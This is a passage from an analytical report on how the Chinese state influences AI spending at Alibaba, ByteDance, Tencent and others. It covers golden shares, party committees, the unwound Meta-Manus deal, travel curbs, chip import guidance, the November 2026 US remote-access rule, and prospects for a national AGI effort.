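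The Financial Times, in an article republished by the NZ Herald, dates the Alibaba purchase to 4 January 2023. Reuters, in Inquirer's *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units*, dates it to December. The new director, Zhou Mo, has the same name as a mid-level official at the Cyberspace Administration. People involved said the agency wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site, Youku, and its web browser. Reuters found a state stake in a second Alibaba unit. The entertainment and culture arm brings in only about 4% of Alibaba's revenue, according to Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*.

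In early 2023, Tencent was pushing for its state shareholder to be a government entity from Shenzhen, its home city, instead of the fund in Beijing. The Beijing fund's company took the stake anyway, for 600,000 yuan ($90,000).

Judging by the prices, the state seems to have bought the stakes to obtain rights rather than as ordinary investments. It paid two million yuan for 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese unit, which values the unit at 200 million yuan ($30 million), a tiny fraction of what investors thought the group was worth.

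### What the state's director can reach

The ByteDance unit's charter, which the Financial Times saw, gives the state's director a say over "business strategy and investment plans", mergers, the allocation of profit, and the choice and pay of the top three executives. The other two directors can outvote the state's director on some of these matters. The state's director has much stronger rights over content. He or she must approve the appointment or dismissal of the editor-in-chief, who acts as chief censor, and can chair the content safety committee or choose its chair.

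Wu Shugang, the first person to hold the post, had run the Cyberspace Administration's division for supervising online commentary, a job that gave him little preparation for judging a server budget. The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* cites reports that Wu rarely attended meetings and that ByteDance usually dealt with the agency directly.

Even a veto over the subsidiary's investment plans might not extend to the group's data-centre budget, because of how these groups are structured. China restricts foreign ownership of internet services, so a group with foreign investors places its licences in a company that Chinese citizens own on paper but the group controls through contracts. Fortune (2023) describes such contractual links between ByteDance's parent and the unit in which the state has its stake. The parent has its own board, which in 2023 consisted of the chief executive,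 Liang Rubo, and four people from investment firms.

Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows how money moves through such a structure. The companies that Weibo controls by contract brought in 86% of its $1.76 billion revenue in 2025. They paid $652 million in service fees to Weibo Technology, which Weibo owns outright. Weibo Technology sets the fees itself, partly based on planned capital expenditure. The state shareholder is not a party to these contracts. It can veto some of the licensed company's financings, but Weibo Technology does not have to bring a server order before the state's director.

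ByteDance publishes no such details. If the unit with the state stake buys servers itself, the state's director presumably has a say in the purchase. Purchases by other subsidiaries, including those for data centres abroad, would not go through that unit's board.

The timing of Tencent's deal is weak evidence that the state's stake affected the company's capex. Capex surged in 2024, the year after the state bought its 1%, but fell for much of 2025 while the state still held the stake.

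Sayari, a company that sells data on corporate ownership, calls golden shares an increasingly important tool of state control (Sayari 2026). Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School told The China Project that officials have several motives for taking such stakes, and that they often want information and access rather than control. The state's rights at ByteDance and Weibo fit Rithmire's view better, with the large exception of content, where the state's director can block a decision.

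### Party committees in practice

Party organisations are far more common than golden shares. By 2020 more than 90% of China's 500 largest private companies had one. Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin, a legal scholar, argues that the existence of a party committee is a poor measure of political influence and that the detailed provisions in a company's charter are a better one.

*Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) examines a campaign that began in 2015 to write the party's role into the charters of state-owned companies. By 2018, about 10% of listed state companies had not complied, although the policy was mandatory for them. Nearly 6% of private companies had adopted such provisions without being required to. According to SCCEI's summary of the study, *CCP Influence over China’s Corporate Governance*, private companies with politically connected directors or chief executives were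 the most likely to do so. Those connections had little effect on what the provisions contained, which suggests that many companies mainly wanted to signal loyalty. Signalling loyalty this way places little burden on a company if its board remains free to decide on investment.

In 2023 the party secretary at the games company NetEase was one of its twelve vice-presidents, and the other members of its party committee also came from senior management. A NetEase manager said the committee had no influence on commercial decisions, though it helped check news content during party congresses. When the same people hold party and company posts, an outsider can hardly tell whether the party is guiding the managers or the managers are running the committee.

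The best evidence that party committees affect investment comes from environmental spending rather than computing. In *Do private firms invest more in environmental protection under political control?*, Guo, Wen and Hu (2024) used a nationwide survey of private firms and found that party committee involvement was associated with significantly higher environmental investment. The result held across different samples and measures. The committees may not be the cause, however, because a company that wants good relations with officials may both welcome a committee and spend more on environmental protection. Regulators also already demand environmental spending, so it is easier to influence than a decision to buy 50 billion yuan of servers.

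There seems to be no documented case of a golden share or a party committee raising, cutting or redirecting a large internet company's capex. Outsiders may have missed one. Rithmire said of party cells' influence on companies' decisions, "Systematically, we really don't know."

### How Meta bought Manus and had to give it up

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web, analyses data and writes reports. Xiao Hong founded its developer, Butterfly Effect, in 2022, and the company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched Manus in March 2025. A month later the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued the company at $500 million. In July the company moved to Singapore under pressure from the United States, according to Caixin Global (2026), and laid off staff in China. On 29 December 2025 Meta bought it for more than $2 billion.

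Chinese authorities began to investigate almost at once. In March 2026 they barred two founders, Xiao and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. Chatly's *China Orders Meta to Unwind $2 Billion Manus AI Acquisition*, a weaker source, adds that the planning ministry had first summoned the two to Beijing. It also cites a Financial Times report that the ministry had originally approved the move to Singapore, and that the problem was that nobody notified the authorities before completing the sale. If so, approval of the move did not protect the founders when they sold.

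On 27 April the planning ministry's office for security reviews of foreign investment published a one-sentence decision. It prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw from the deal, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The decision did not name Meta, and the office gave no reasons.

The decision came from the office that administers the foreign investment review measures that took effect in 2021, and the law firm O'Melveny infers that those measures were the legal basis. Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported prohibition in China's AI sector under the measures. Officials had to read them broadly to cover a company in Singapore. They described the target as the Manus "project" instead of naming a legal entity, which O'Melveny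 takes as a sign that they were focusing on the underlying Chinese business rather than its corporate form. Caixin Global also mentions concerns about technology exports and competition, but officials published no reasons, so outsiders can't tell which concern was decisive.

Meta insisted that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", according to MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026), but it agreed to unwind it. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become an independent company again. ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that some users had until 23 August to back up everything they had created with Manus since the day of the sale, or they would lose it. The founders were back in control by September, but China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China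 Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) describes the ownership as unsettled, with Tencent possibly becoming the largest shareholder.

A Chinese agency would struggle to enforce such an order in an American or Singaporean court, but it had more direct leverage over the founders. Meta had structured the purchase as an "acqui-hire", a deal in which the buyer mainly wants the staff, and two of the most important people, Xiao and Ji, could not leave China. There seems to be no public confirmation that they are free to travel again. Meta also sells advertising to Chinese exporters, which may have given it another reason not to contest the order.

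The order undid a sale worth more than $2 billion, but officials are not known to have directed any of that money to a project of their own. A purchase by Tencent would come closer to putting private money into something the state might favor. But buying all of Manus at Meta's price would cost Tencent only about a sixth of its capex in the third quarter of 2026. Tencent, which already sells an AI agent for office work, could also want Manus for commercial reasons.

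The case probably matters more to start-ups than to the big firms. Bloomberg reported, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), that the government then restricted American investment in companies with sensitive technology. Founders who can no longer count on American investors or buyers will depend more on state funds and on companies such as Tencent and Alibaba.

### Permission to travel

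In early 2025 officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang advised leading AI researchers and executives not to visit the United States, but did not formally ban travel there. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, the officials feared that travellers might reveal technical secrets or that the US might detain them as bargaining chips.

During 2026, China's restrictions on travel by AI staff tightened into a requirement to ask permission. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that the controls began at DeepSeek and that top researchers at other private companies then had to hand their passports to their employers. By May the requirement covered some people at Alibaba, according to Fortune (2026), though it was unclear whether seniority or the type of work decided who needed approval. China had long restricted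 travel by academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies, but had not previously extended the restrictions to private AI firms.

Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the travel limits were extended in September to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for short trips. The measures are not a complete ban, and they may not apply to every restricted employee's family. Officials plan to add more people over time.

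The published rules are narrower than these practices. Cabinet regulations in force since 15 September 2026 allow officials to stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken rules on export control or technology transfer in a way that could endanger the country's industrial or technological security. This provision does not cover engineers who have broken no rule, so the approval requirement for AI staff seems to rest largely on informal window guidance.

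A national AGI effort would need experienced engineers, and travel limits help keep them within the state's reach. The limits do not assign anyone to a project, so an Alibaba researcher who needs permission to attend a conference in Singapore still works on the models Alibaba chooses. They may also drive away some of the people they are meant to keep, since Bloomberg expects ambitious specialists to have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Recruiting from abroad could also become harder. ByteDance hired the head of its research team from Google DeepMind in 2025, and anyone considering a similar move now has to consider how easily they could leave again.

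### Influence without an order

In the cases of Manus and the travel limits, officials blocked an action or required permission for it. The evidence that they can set a large private company's budget is much weaker. But the most effective influence may leave no public trace, because managers who know what the leadership wants may act before anyone tells them to.

Nye and Sun (2026) argue in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* that the punishment of Ant and Didi taught companies to match their investments to party goals in advance, which made orders less necessary. Their main example among the large firms is Alibaba's 380 billion yuan pledge, which came a week after Xi met entrepreneurs in February 2025. They even claim that alignment has become the companies' primary objective and that profit follows from it.

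The timing fits their argument better than the amounts do. The pledge required Alibaba to spend only about a quarter more than it was probably already spending. Tencent's founder attended the same meeting, yet Tencent's capex more than halved between the first and third quarters of 2025. A chip shortage explains much of that fall, but Tencent's large share buybacks late that year would be an odd choice for a company that put the party's goals ahead of profit.

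Nye and Sun also argue that companies conform because the state controls resources they need, above all computing power. This is plausible for start-ups. Shanghai, for example, announced 6 billion yuan ($0.9 billion) of computing vouchers in 2025, far more than Shenzhen's annual limit. But that sum would cover only about eleven days of Alibaba's capex at its pace in the September quarter of 2026. Government purchasing could matter more to the large firms, because a big customer can change a supplier's investment plans without giving it instructions. Nye and Sun believe that public bodies and state-affiliated companies account for a substantial part of the demand for Alibaba's cloud, but they give no figure.

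Outsiders can't readily tell whether a company is anticipating the party's wishes or wants the same thing for its own reasons. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, invested 1.2 billion yuan ($179 million) between 2019 and 2021 and acquired roughly 10,000 advanced chips. Nye and Sun see this as an early case of alignment, but it is equally consistent with a founder who wanted to do AI research and had trading profits to spend on it. Distinguishing the two motives requires a case in which following the party's preference costs a company money.

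Secrecy also has limits. Officials never published the approval requirement for AI staff, but Bloomberg reported it within months. An instruction to redirect tens of billions of yuan would involve more people, including suppliers and lenders. A change of that size would probably also show in the quarterly accounts of Alibaba, Tencent or Baidu. A smaller request, such as building a data centre in a favoured province, could easily stay hidden, and so might a large one at ByteDance, which does not publish accounts.

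## Which chips the firms may buy: pressure from Beijing and rules from Washington

Chinese officials have intervened most directly in the large internet firms' AI spending by restricting which chips they buy. Between August 2025 and August 2026 they kept the firms from buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia accelerators that the US government was willing to license. The firms spent some of the money on Chinese chips and some on data centres abroad, and in 2025 they probably left some unspent. In November 2026 a US rule put the foreign data centres in doubt. Within two weeks Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving parts of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers.

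### Instructions on chips in 2025

The H20 was an accelerator that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export limits. Nvidia sold more than a million H20s in 2024, according to MERICS, while Huawei sold only 200,000 AI chips despite lower prices. In April 2025 Washington began requiring export licences for the H20 and planned to refuse most applications. It reversed course in July, and in August agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the chip.

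By then the Cyberspace Administration had begun to object. On 31 July it summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors", hidden ways to track or disable the chips, which Nvidia denied having built. Reuters reported in August that officials had asked Tencent, ByteDance and other firms why they needed the H20 when they could buy from domestic suppliers. The Information went further, reporting that officials had told firms to suspend orders. Officials published nothing, so this was window guidance. But in early September Reuters reported that Alibaba and ByteDance still wanted the chips and were asking Nvidia for reassurance that it was processing their orders.

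Nvidia's accounts give the best measure of the effect. The company thought it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October 2025 if political obstacles eased, but sold about $50 million. It blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. Washington was also slow to issue licences, so Beijing's guidance does not explain the whole shortfall.

The next instruction concerned the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. On 17 September the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering it. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. At the price Reuters reported, about 50,000 yuan ($7,500) each, an order of 20,000 to 90,000 chips would have cost between 1 billion and 4.5 billion yuan. A day earlier, Reuters had found that some large firms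 had already decided against the chip because it performed poorly for its price, so the instruction probably prevented less spending than these figures suggest.

According to Reuters, Chinese officials issued guidance in November that new data centres with any state funding could use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects one by one. Reuters did not identify the agencies behind the guidance and could not establish whether it applied nationwide. Reuters counted more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data centres since 2021, but that includes buildings and finished projects, so the value of the chips affected must be far lower.

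The ban had little direct effect on Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which pay for most of their computing themselves and could avoid it by not taking state money. It mainly targeted local governments and the state-owned telecoms operators, and it guaranteed customers for Chinese chip designers. Alibaba's T-Head was one beneficiary, since China Unicom had already installed its chips in a data centre in Qinghai.

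### Cheaper electricity for domestic chips

Local governments also subsidised the use of domestic chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres, but only for those that ran on domestic chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had complained to officials about higher power costs, because domestic chips used 30 to 50% more electricity than an H20 for the same output. With power at half price, the firms would pay 25 to 35% less for that electricity than if they used H20s at the full price.

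The discount is small next to the cost of the hardware. Epoch AI estimated that the VNET data centre in Inner Mongolia, which has a capacity of 221 megawatts, cost $8.4 billion (56 billion yuan). Running at full load all year, it would use about 970 million yuan of electricity at an assumed price of 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Halving that bill would save 485 million yuan a year, less than 1% of the construction cost. A saving of this size could settle a close decision between two chips but would not make up for a large difference in performance.

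The firms were evidently buying some domestic chips partly to satisfy the government, since they would have had less reason to complain to officials and ask for compensation if they had chosen the chips purely on commercial grounds. They were also able to get something in return.

### The H200: licensed in Washington, delayed in Beijing

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of each sale. The H200 has nearly seven times the peak computing speed of the H20. By May 2026 Washington had licensed about ten firms to buy the H200, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the online retailer JD.com, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

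China's response changed several times. In January, Reuters reported that customs officers had been told not to admit Nvidia's H200 and that officials had told companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month, Reuters reported that officials had approved in principle the import of several hundred thousand H200s, most of them for three large internet firms. But every purchase still needed separate approval from the planning ministry. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

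The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August. The US had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted most of those kept outside the mainland so that domestic chipmakers could grow. Regulators told the firms they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system.

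Tom's Hardware doubts that Hong Kong can supply enough power for the remaining 90,000 H200 chips in one company's allowance. A standard server draws nearly 1.3 kilowatts per H200, so the chips would need about 115 megawatts, not counting cooling.

ByteDance had expected to pay $20,000 per chip. At that price, the 10,000 chips delivered were worth $200 million, or 1.3 billion yuan, little more than 1% of the 100 billion yuan that ByteDance had reportedly planned to spend on Nvidia chips in 2026 if sales went ahead. Nvidia held about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, worth around $10 billion at the same price. Even after the first deliveries, it expected no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

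In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) argues that the opening came too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already taken the market. They had done so partly because officials kept Nvidia out. But ByteDance's plans suggest that plenty of demand for the H200 remained.

| Measure | Who was behind it | Form | Money at stake | Where it probably went |
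|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, August 2025 | Cyberspace Administration | Window guidance | $2–5 billion in one quarter | Partly unspent |
| RTX Pro 6000D, September 2025 | Cyberspace Administration | Window guidance | $0.15–0.7 billion (est.) | Unknown |
| State-funded data centres, November 2025 | Agencies not identified | Condition on public money | Unknown | Domestic chips, or cancelled projects |
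| Power discounts, November 2025 | Local governments | Subsidy | Up to half of a power bill | Users of domestic chips |
| H200, December 2025 to August 2026 | Planning ministry | Approval of each purchase | About $10 billion of unsold stock | Domestic chips and foreign data centres |

The same kind of veto mainly cut the firms' spending in 2025 but steered it toward domestic chips in 2026. When officials discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025, Chinese factories could not supply enough substitutes, and capex fell at both Tencent and Alibaba, though Tencent had the cash to buy more. By 2026 more domestic chips were available, partly because, as Rhodium Group notes, output had risen at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The firms' budgets grew despite the delays to the H200, and ByteDance gave domestic chips a larger share.

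### The US rule of November 2026

Chinese companies had been legally allowed to rent Nvidia chips abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described this remote access as "a path of least resistance" for those that could not obtain the hardware. A rule restricting such access took effect on 19 November 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's announcement (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau.

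BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The same rule applies when the customers are companies from Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or foreign subsidiaries of any of these companies. A data centre that takes on such customers later must get a licence itself. BIS will consider applications case by case.

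The threshold for a large amount is 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 of them. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) equates it to about 330 of the newer B200s. A data centre of that size would cost about $24 million, based on Epoch AI's cost estimate for the American site Colossus 2. Alibaba's capital spending reached that amount every seven hours in the September quarter.

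Splitting the work among many small sites would help Chinese firms only a little. The threshold also applies to linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites connected to share work and data as a single unit. Chinese firms could still rent small separate clusters to answer users' questions, but training a leading model takes far more chips working closely together. By the low estimate, Chinese firms rent 670,000 H100-equivalents from US cloud companies, and they would have to spread these over almost 900 unlinked data centres to keep each one below the threshold.

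Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments could be challenged. Even so, few operators will want to risk their supply of Nvidia's next chips to serve Chinese tenants. The rule is open for comment until 19 January, so the details may still change.

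The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file reports. ByteDance's $25 billion project in Thailand therefore faces a licence requirement because of both its location and its user. Its data centre in Finland is outside the five countries but still subject to the remote-access rule, which applies everywhere.

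The remote-access requirement exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use. This exemption helps ByteDance more than the other firms, since TikTok can presumably keep using Nvidia chips abroad to choose videos. But ByteDance could not simply use the same machines for its next language model, because switching from a permitted use to a restricted one also requires a licence.

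The two governments' policies now leave Chinese firms few places to put Nvidia chips. Beijing has wanted most H200s kept off the mainland, while Washington restricts the Southeast Asian countries where the firms were building. Beijing could ease some of the pressure by admitting more H200s, but that would take customers from the Chinese chipmakers it has been trying to help.

### The 2027 budgets

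On 2 December Reuters reported the first budget changes that followed. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, one source said. According to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), Tencent may move up to half of its budget for renting and buying Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers. If it lost all access to Nvidia, most of that budget would go to Chinese suppliers.

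Half of 30 billion yuan is 15 billion ($2.2 billion), but the amount Tencent moves could be larger, because the 30 billion is a minimum for chips and the budget that Tencent may divide also includes rent. It could also be much smaller if Tencent decides to move less than half. The 30 billion is modest compared with the roughly 260 billion yuan of cash capex that Tencent's guidance implies for 2027.

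Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware abroad but is now moving part of that money to domestic chips, especially those from T-Head. ByteDance will put more into its own accelerators and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer. Neither company's figure is public. If Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each moved 15 billion yuan, the total would be 45 billion ($6.7 billion), about 5 or 6% of what they and Baidu will probably spend on capex in 2026.

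None of the three has decided on a final amount, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Sources told Reuters that total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies would probably grow more slowly, and one expected Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. This is consistent with Tencent's November forecast to investors of cash capex near its peak but lower prepayments.

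The shift could also raise reported capex while total spending falls, because servers that Tencent buys for a data centre in China count as capex, but rent for servers abroad mostly does not. A rise in Chinese capex in 2027 would be weak evidence that the firms were adding more computing power.

### Beijing's wishes, US denial and the firms' own hedging

The H20 and H200 episodes are the clearest evidence of Beijing's influence. Washington had agreed to the sales and the firms wanted the chips, yet they bought very few. US delays were part of the reason, especially before the licences of spring 2026. After that, the main obstacle was getting the planning ministry's approval. Prudence cannot explain the low purchases, since firms worried about losing access to Nvidia would have had good reason to stockpile as many chips as they could.

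After more than a year of pressure from Beijing, Tencent still intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. Beijing had limited what the firms could bring into the mainland, but they still preferred Nvidia, and it seems to have tolerated their use of Nvidia machines abroad. Perhaps officials cared more about the domestic market for chips than about where the firms trained their models. They may also have accepted that the firms needed those machines to keep up with American laboratories.

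The US rule explains the 2027 shift better than pressure from Beijing does. The firms began revising their budgets within two weeks of the rule, and Reuters's sources directly linked the revisions to it. Chinese officials had sought a similar change since the summer of 2025 but had obtained only part of it, so the rule moved the firms' spending towards Beijing's goal faster than Beijing's own pressure had.

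The firms had also been preparing alternatives for years. Alibaba founded T-Head in 2018, Baidu announced its first Kunlun chip that year, and Tencent began investing in the chip designer Enflame. All this preceded the US controls on AI chips of October 2022, which Morrison Foerster treats as the start of the current series. Huawei was Tencent's largest domestic supplier in 2026, before the new rule. Commercial reasons probably explain why these options existed, but they do not explain how heavily the firms now use them, because firms with a free choice would hardly have complained about the power bills of domestic chips or reserved billions for Nvidia's.

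Beijing was mainly responsible for the unsold H200s, and Washington for the change to the 2027 budgets. Purchases of domestic chips grew between mid-2025 and late 2026 for a mix of reasons that published figures cannot separate. Both governments gave the firms reason to doubt that they could rely on American chips, since Washington cut off the H20 in April 2025 and Beijing discouraged its purchase four months later.

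Beijing's earlier steering probably made the firms' 2027 shift to domestic suppliers possible, though it did not set the timing. Beijing had supported those suppliers through the chip funds, the ban in state-funded data centres and the restrictions on imports. Without these measures, the US rule might have reduced the firms' spending, as the 2025 shortage did, instead of redirecting it. This is a strong objection to giving Washington most of the credit for the shift.

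This is the strongest documented case of the state redirecting AI capex, but it concerned only the choice of supplier. Officials are not known, in any of these episodes, to have chosen what the firms did with the chips. A firm that bought Huawei accelerators instead of H200s still used them for its own models and customers.

### What Chinese factories can supply

The firms' ability to spend the money as planned depends on a small number of factories. In 2025 SMIC was the only Chinese company that could make advanced 7-nanometre chips, according to MERICS. (The number names a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean more computing power from the same area and electricity.) Huawei had access to up to 70% of its capacity for these chips. Cambricon and the other designers that relied on SMIC had to compete for the rest.

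Late in 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C accelerators in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, and that Cambricon wanted to more than triple its output to 500,000 accelerators. A 910C has about four-fifths of an H100's peak speed, so 600,000 would equal about 480,000 H100s, well under half the H100-equivalents Epoch AI counted at Colossus 2 alone. Cambricon's target was even less certain, because only about one in five of its best chips came off SMIC's production line working.

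Making the processor is only one step in producing an AI chip. MERICS found that Chinese designers also lacked a domestic source of high-bandwidth memory and had little capacity for advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. The 910C depends heavily on packaging because it combines two older 910B chips. Output has risen since MERICS reported this, but Reuters's sources said in December 2026 that Chinese factories still could not keep pace with demand.

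Some designers had avoided the bottleneck by having their chips made in Taiwan or South Korea. A source told Reuters that several still had access to 7-nanometre production at TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, until 19 November 2026. TSMC could previously accept a Chinese design after checking that its computing power was below the US limits. The new rule ends that option for Chinese customers because it presumes that their advanced chips are subject to US controls, so the customer needs a US licence unless an exception applies.

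TSMC reacted at once. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that it halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below for customers without a licence. These customers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips, but not with high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Most leading AI chips are made at 7 nanometres or below. TSMC must also check parent companies, major shareholders and shipping routes, which makes it harder to order through a subsidiary in Singapore or Taiwan. The Financial Times reported that Samsung had also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers.

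Washington's list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD and Apple but no company from mainland China. The rule may affect more than AI accelerators, because its presumption covers advanced logic chips in general. The central processor that ByteDance is designing with Qualcomm for early 2027 could fall under the rule unless Qualcomm counts as its designer or the chip qualifies for an exception.

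*Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers grew by 64% in the September quarter, and identifies mass production of the company's own chips as the main obstacle to further growth. If designers that have lost access to TSMC or Samsung turn to SMIC, competition will increase for the factory space that all Chinese designers need.

This could give officials a new form of leverage. SMIC received money from the first phase of the national chip fund, and someone has to decide whether its next production line makes chips for Huawei, T-Head or Cambricon. By influencing that decision, the state could affect how much computing power Alibaba or ByteDance obtains without changing their budgets. The allocation is already uneven, with a large share going to Huawei, but Huawei might have secured much of that without state influence because it was a big early customer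 with strong technical ties to SMIC.

### Slower models

Switching chips takes engineering time even when enough are available. Developers wrote most existing AI models with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. To use Huawei's chips, they have to adapt their code to CANN, Huawei's equivalent. In 2025 MERICS described frequent random crashes with Huawei's system and warned that a model written for one of Huawei's Ascend chips might need significant changes to run on the next. A crash on one machine can interrupt a training run that uses thousands, so reliability matters more in training than in answering users.

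That description is somewhat dated. ByteDance trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips in 2025, and Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips. Large firms can evidently train models on Chinese chips, but they employ far more engineers than a start-up and can keep using older Nvidia machines in the meantime.

The start-ups are already falling behind schedule. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its next model, Kimi K4, would then not arrive until mid-2027. Cornelißen, citing The Information, writes that Nvidia chips in other countries were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

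Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but by the time Cornelißen wrote, it was aiming for the end of the year. The US restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. These forecasts come from unnamed insiders, and the chip rule is only one of the causes they give. American companies have also made their models harder to distil, which particularly affects developers that relied on distillation. ByteDance says it does not use the technique, so its release dates in 2027 should show more clearly how much the loss of foreign chips delays new models.

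## Could the spending be pooled into a national AGI effort?

China has no known national AGI effort. No published plan, speech or news report up to early December 2026 describes a programme that aims to build AGI and lets officials decide where Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu put money, chips or staff. State-backed institutes do work on AGI, and a state fund holds voting shares in DeepSeek, whose founder wants to build it. If the party pooled the firms' spending, it would have $8 billion to $60 billion a year by a rough calculation, less than half of Meta's budget for 2026.

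### What the policy documents ask for

The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about using AI. Its best-known targets are for use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research group, argues that the policy also made AGI part of national planning. Johnson points to its calls for scientific foundation models, companies built around AI and AI agents in government, all of which need capable models. But Johnson calls such capabilities "AGI-adjacent", and none of the passages quoted in the article sets AGI as a target or gives it a budget.

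The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 is more explicit. A clause on agents, robots and other technologies ends with "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in the English translation on the website of WKO, the Austrian chamber of commerce. The same chapter promises feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters and nationwide scheduling of computing power, but says the market should guide how companies build and run them. The plan's goals for brain research include a "brain-inspired general intelligence system".

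Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The Politburo had already told officials in April 2023 to take the development of general AI seriously. Trivium's Kendra Schaefer takes the word "exploring" as a sign that Beijing doubts that scaling up today's models is the only route to AGI, or does not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept.

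The Chinese term in the five-year plan can mean AGI or simply general-purpose AI, and its translation is disputed. The writer Johanna Costigan prefers the weaker meaning in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). Zilan Qian replies in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan lists general-purpose large models separately, so the term must now mean something more. Qian's argument about the wording is stronger, but the clause fills less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, as the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out. The government's annual work report for 2026 does not mention AGI.

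The plan uses the language of mobilisation, promising "unconventional measures", for chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but not for AI models. In state research projects, it gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical routes and partners and to distribute the funds. That would be an unlikely first step if officials meant to take over the companies' AI budgets. However, another clause brings suitable corporate projects into the national science programme, which would give the state a convenient way to adopt a company's AGI project later.

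### What leaders said, up to November 2026

At the April 2025 Politburo study session, Xi Jinping called for China to win the advantage in AI and for an innovation system led by companies. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the leadership on AI at the session, takes AGI seriously. According to Qian, he expects it to deal with people and physical surroundings as well as data.

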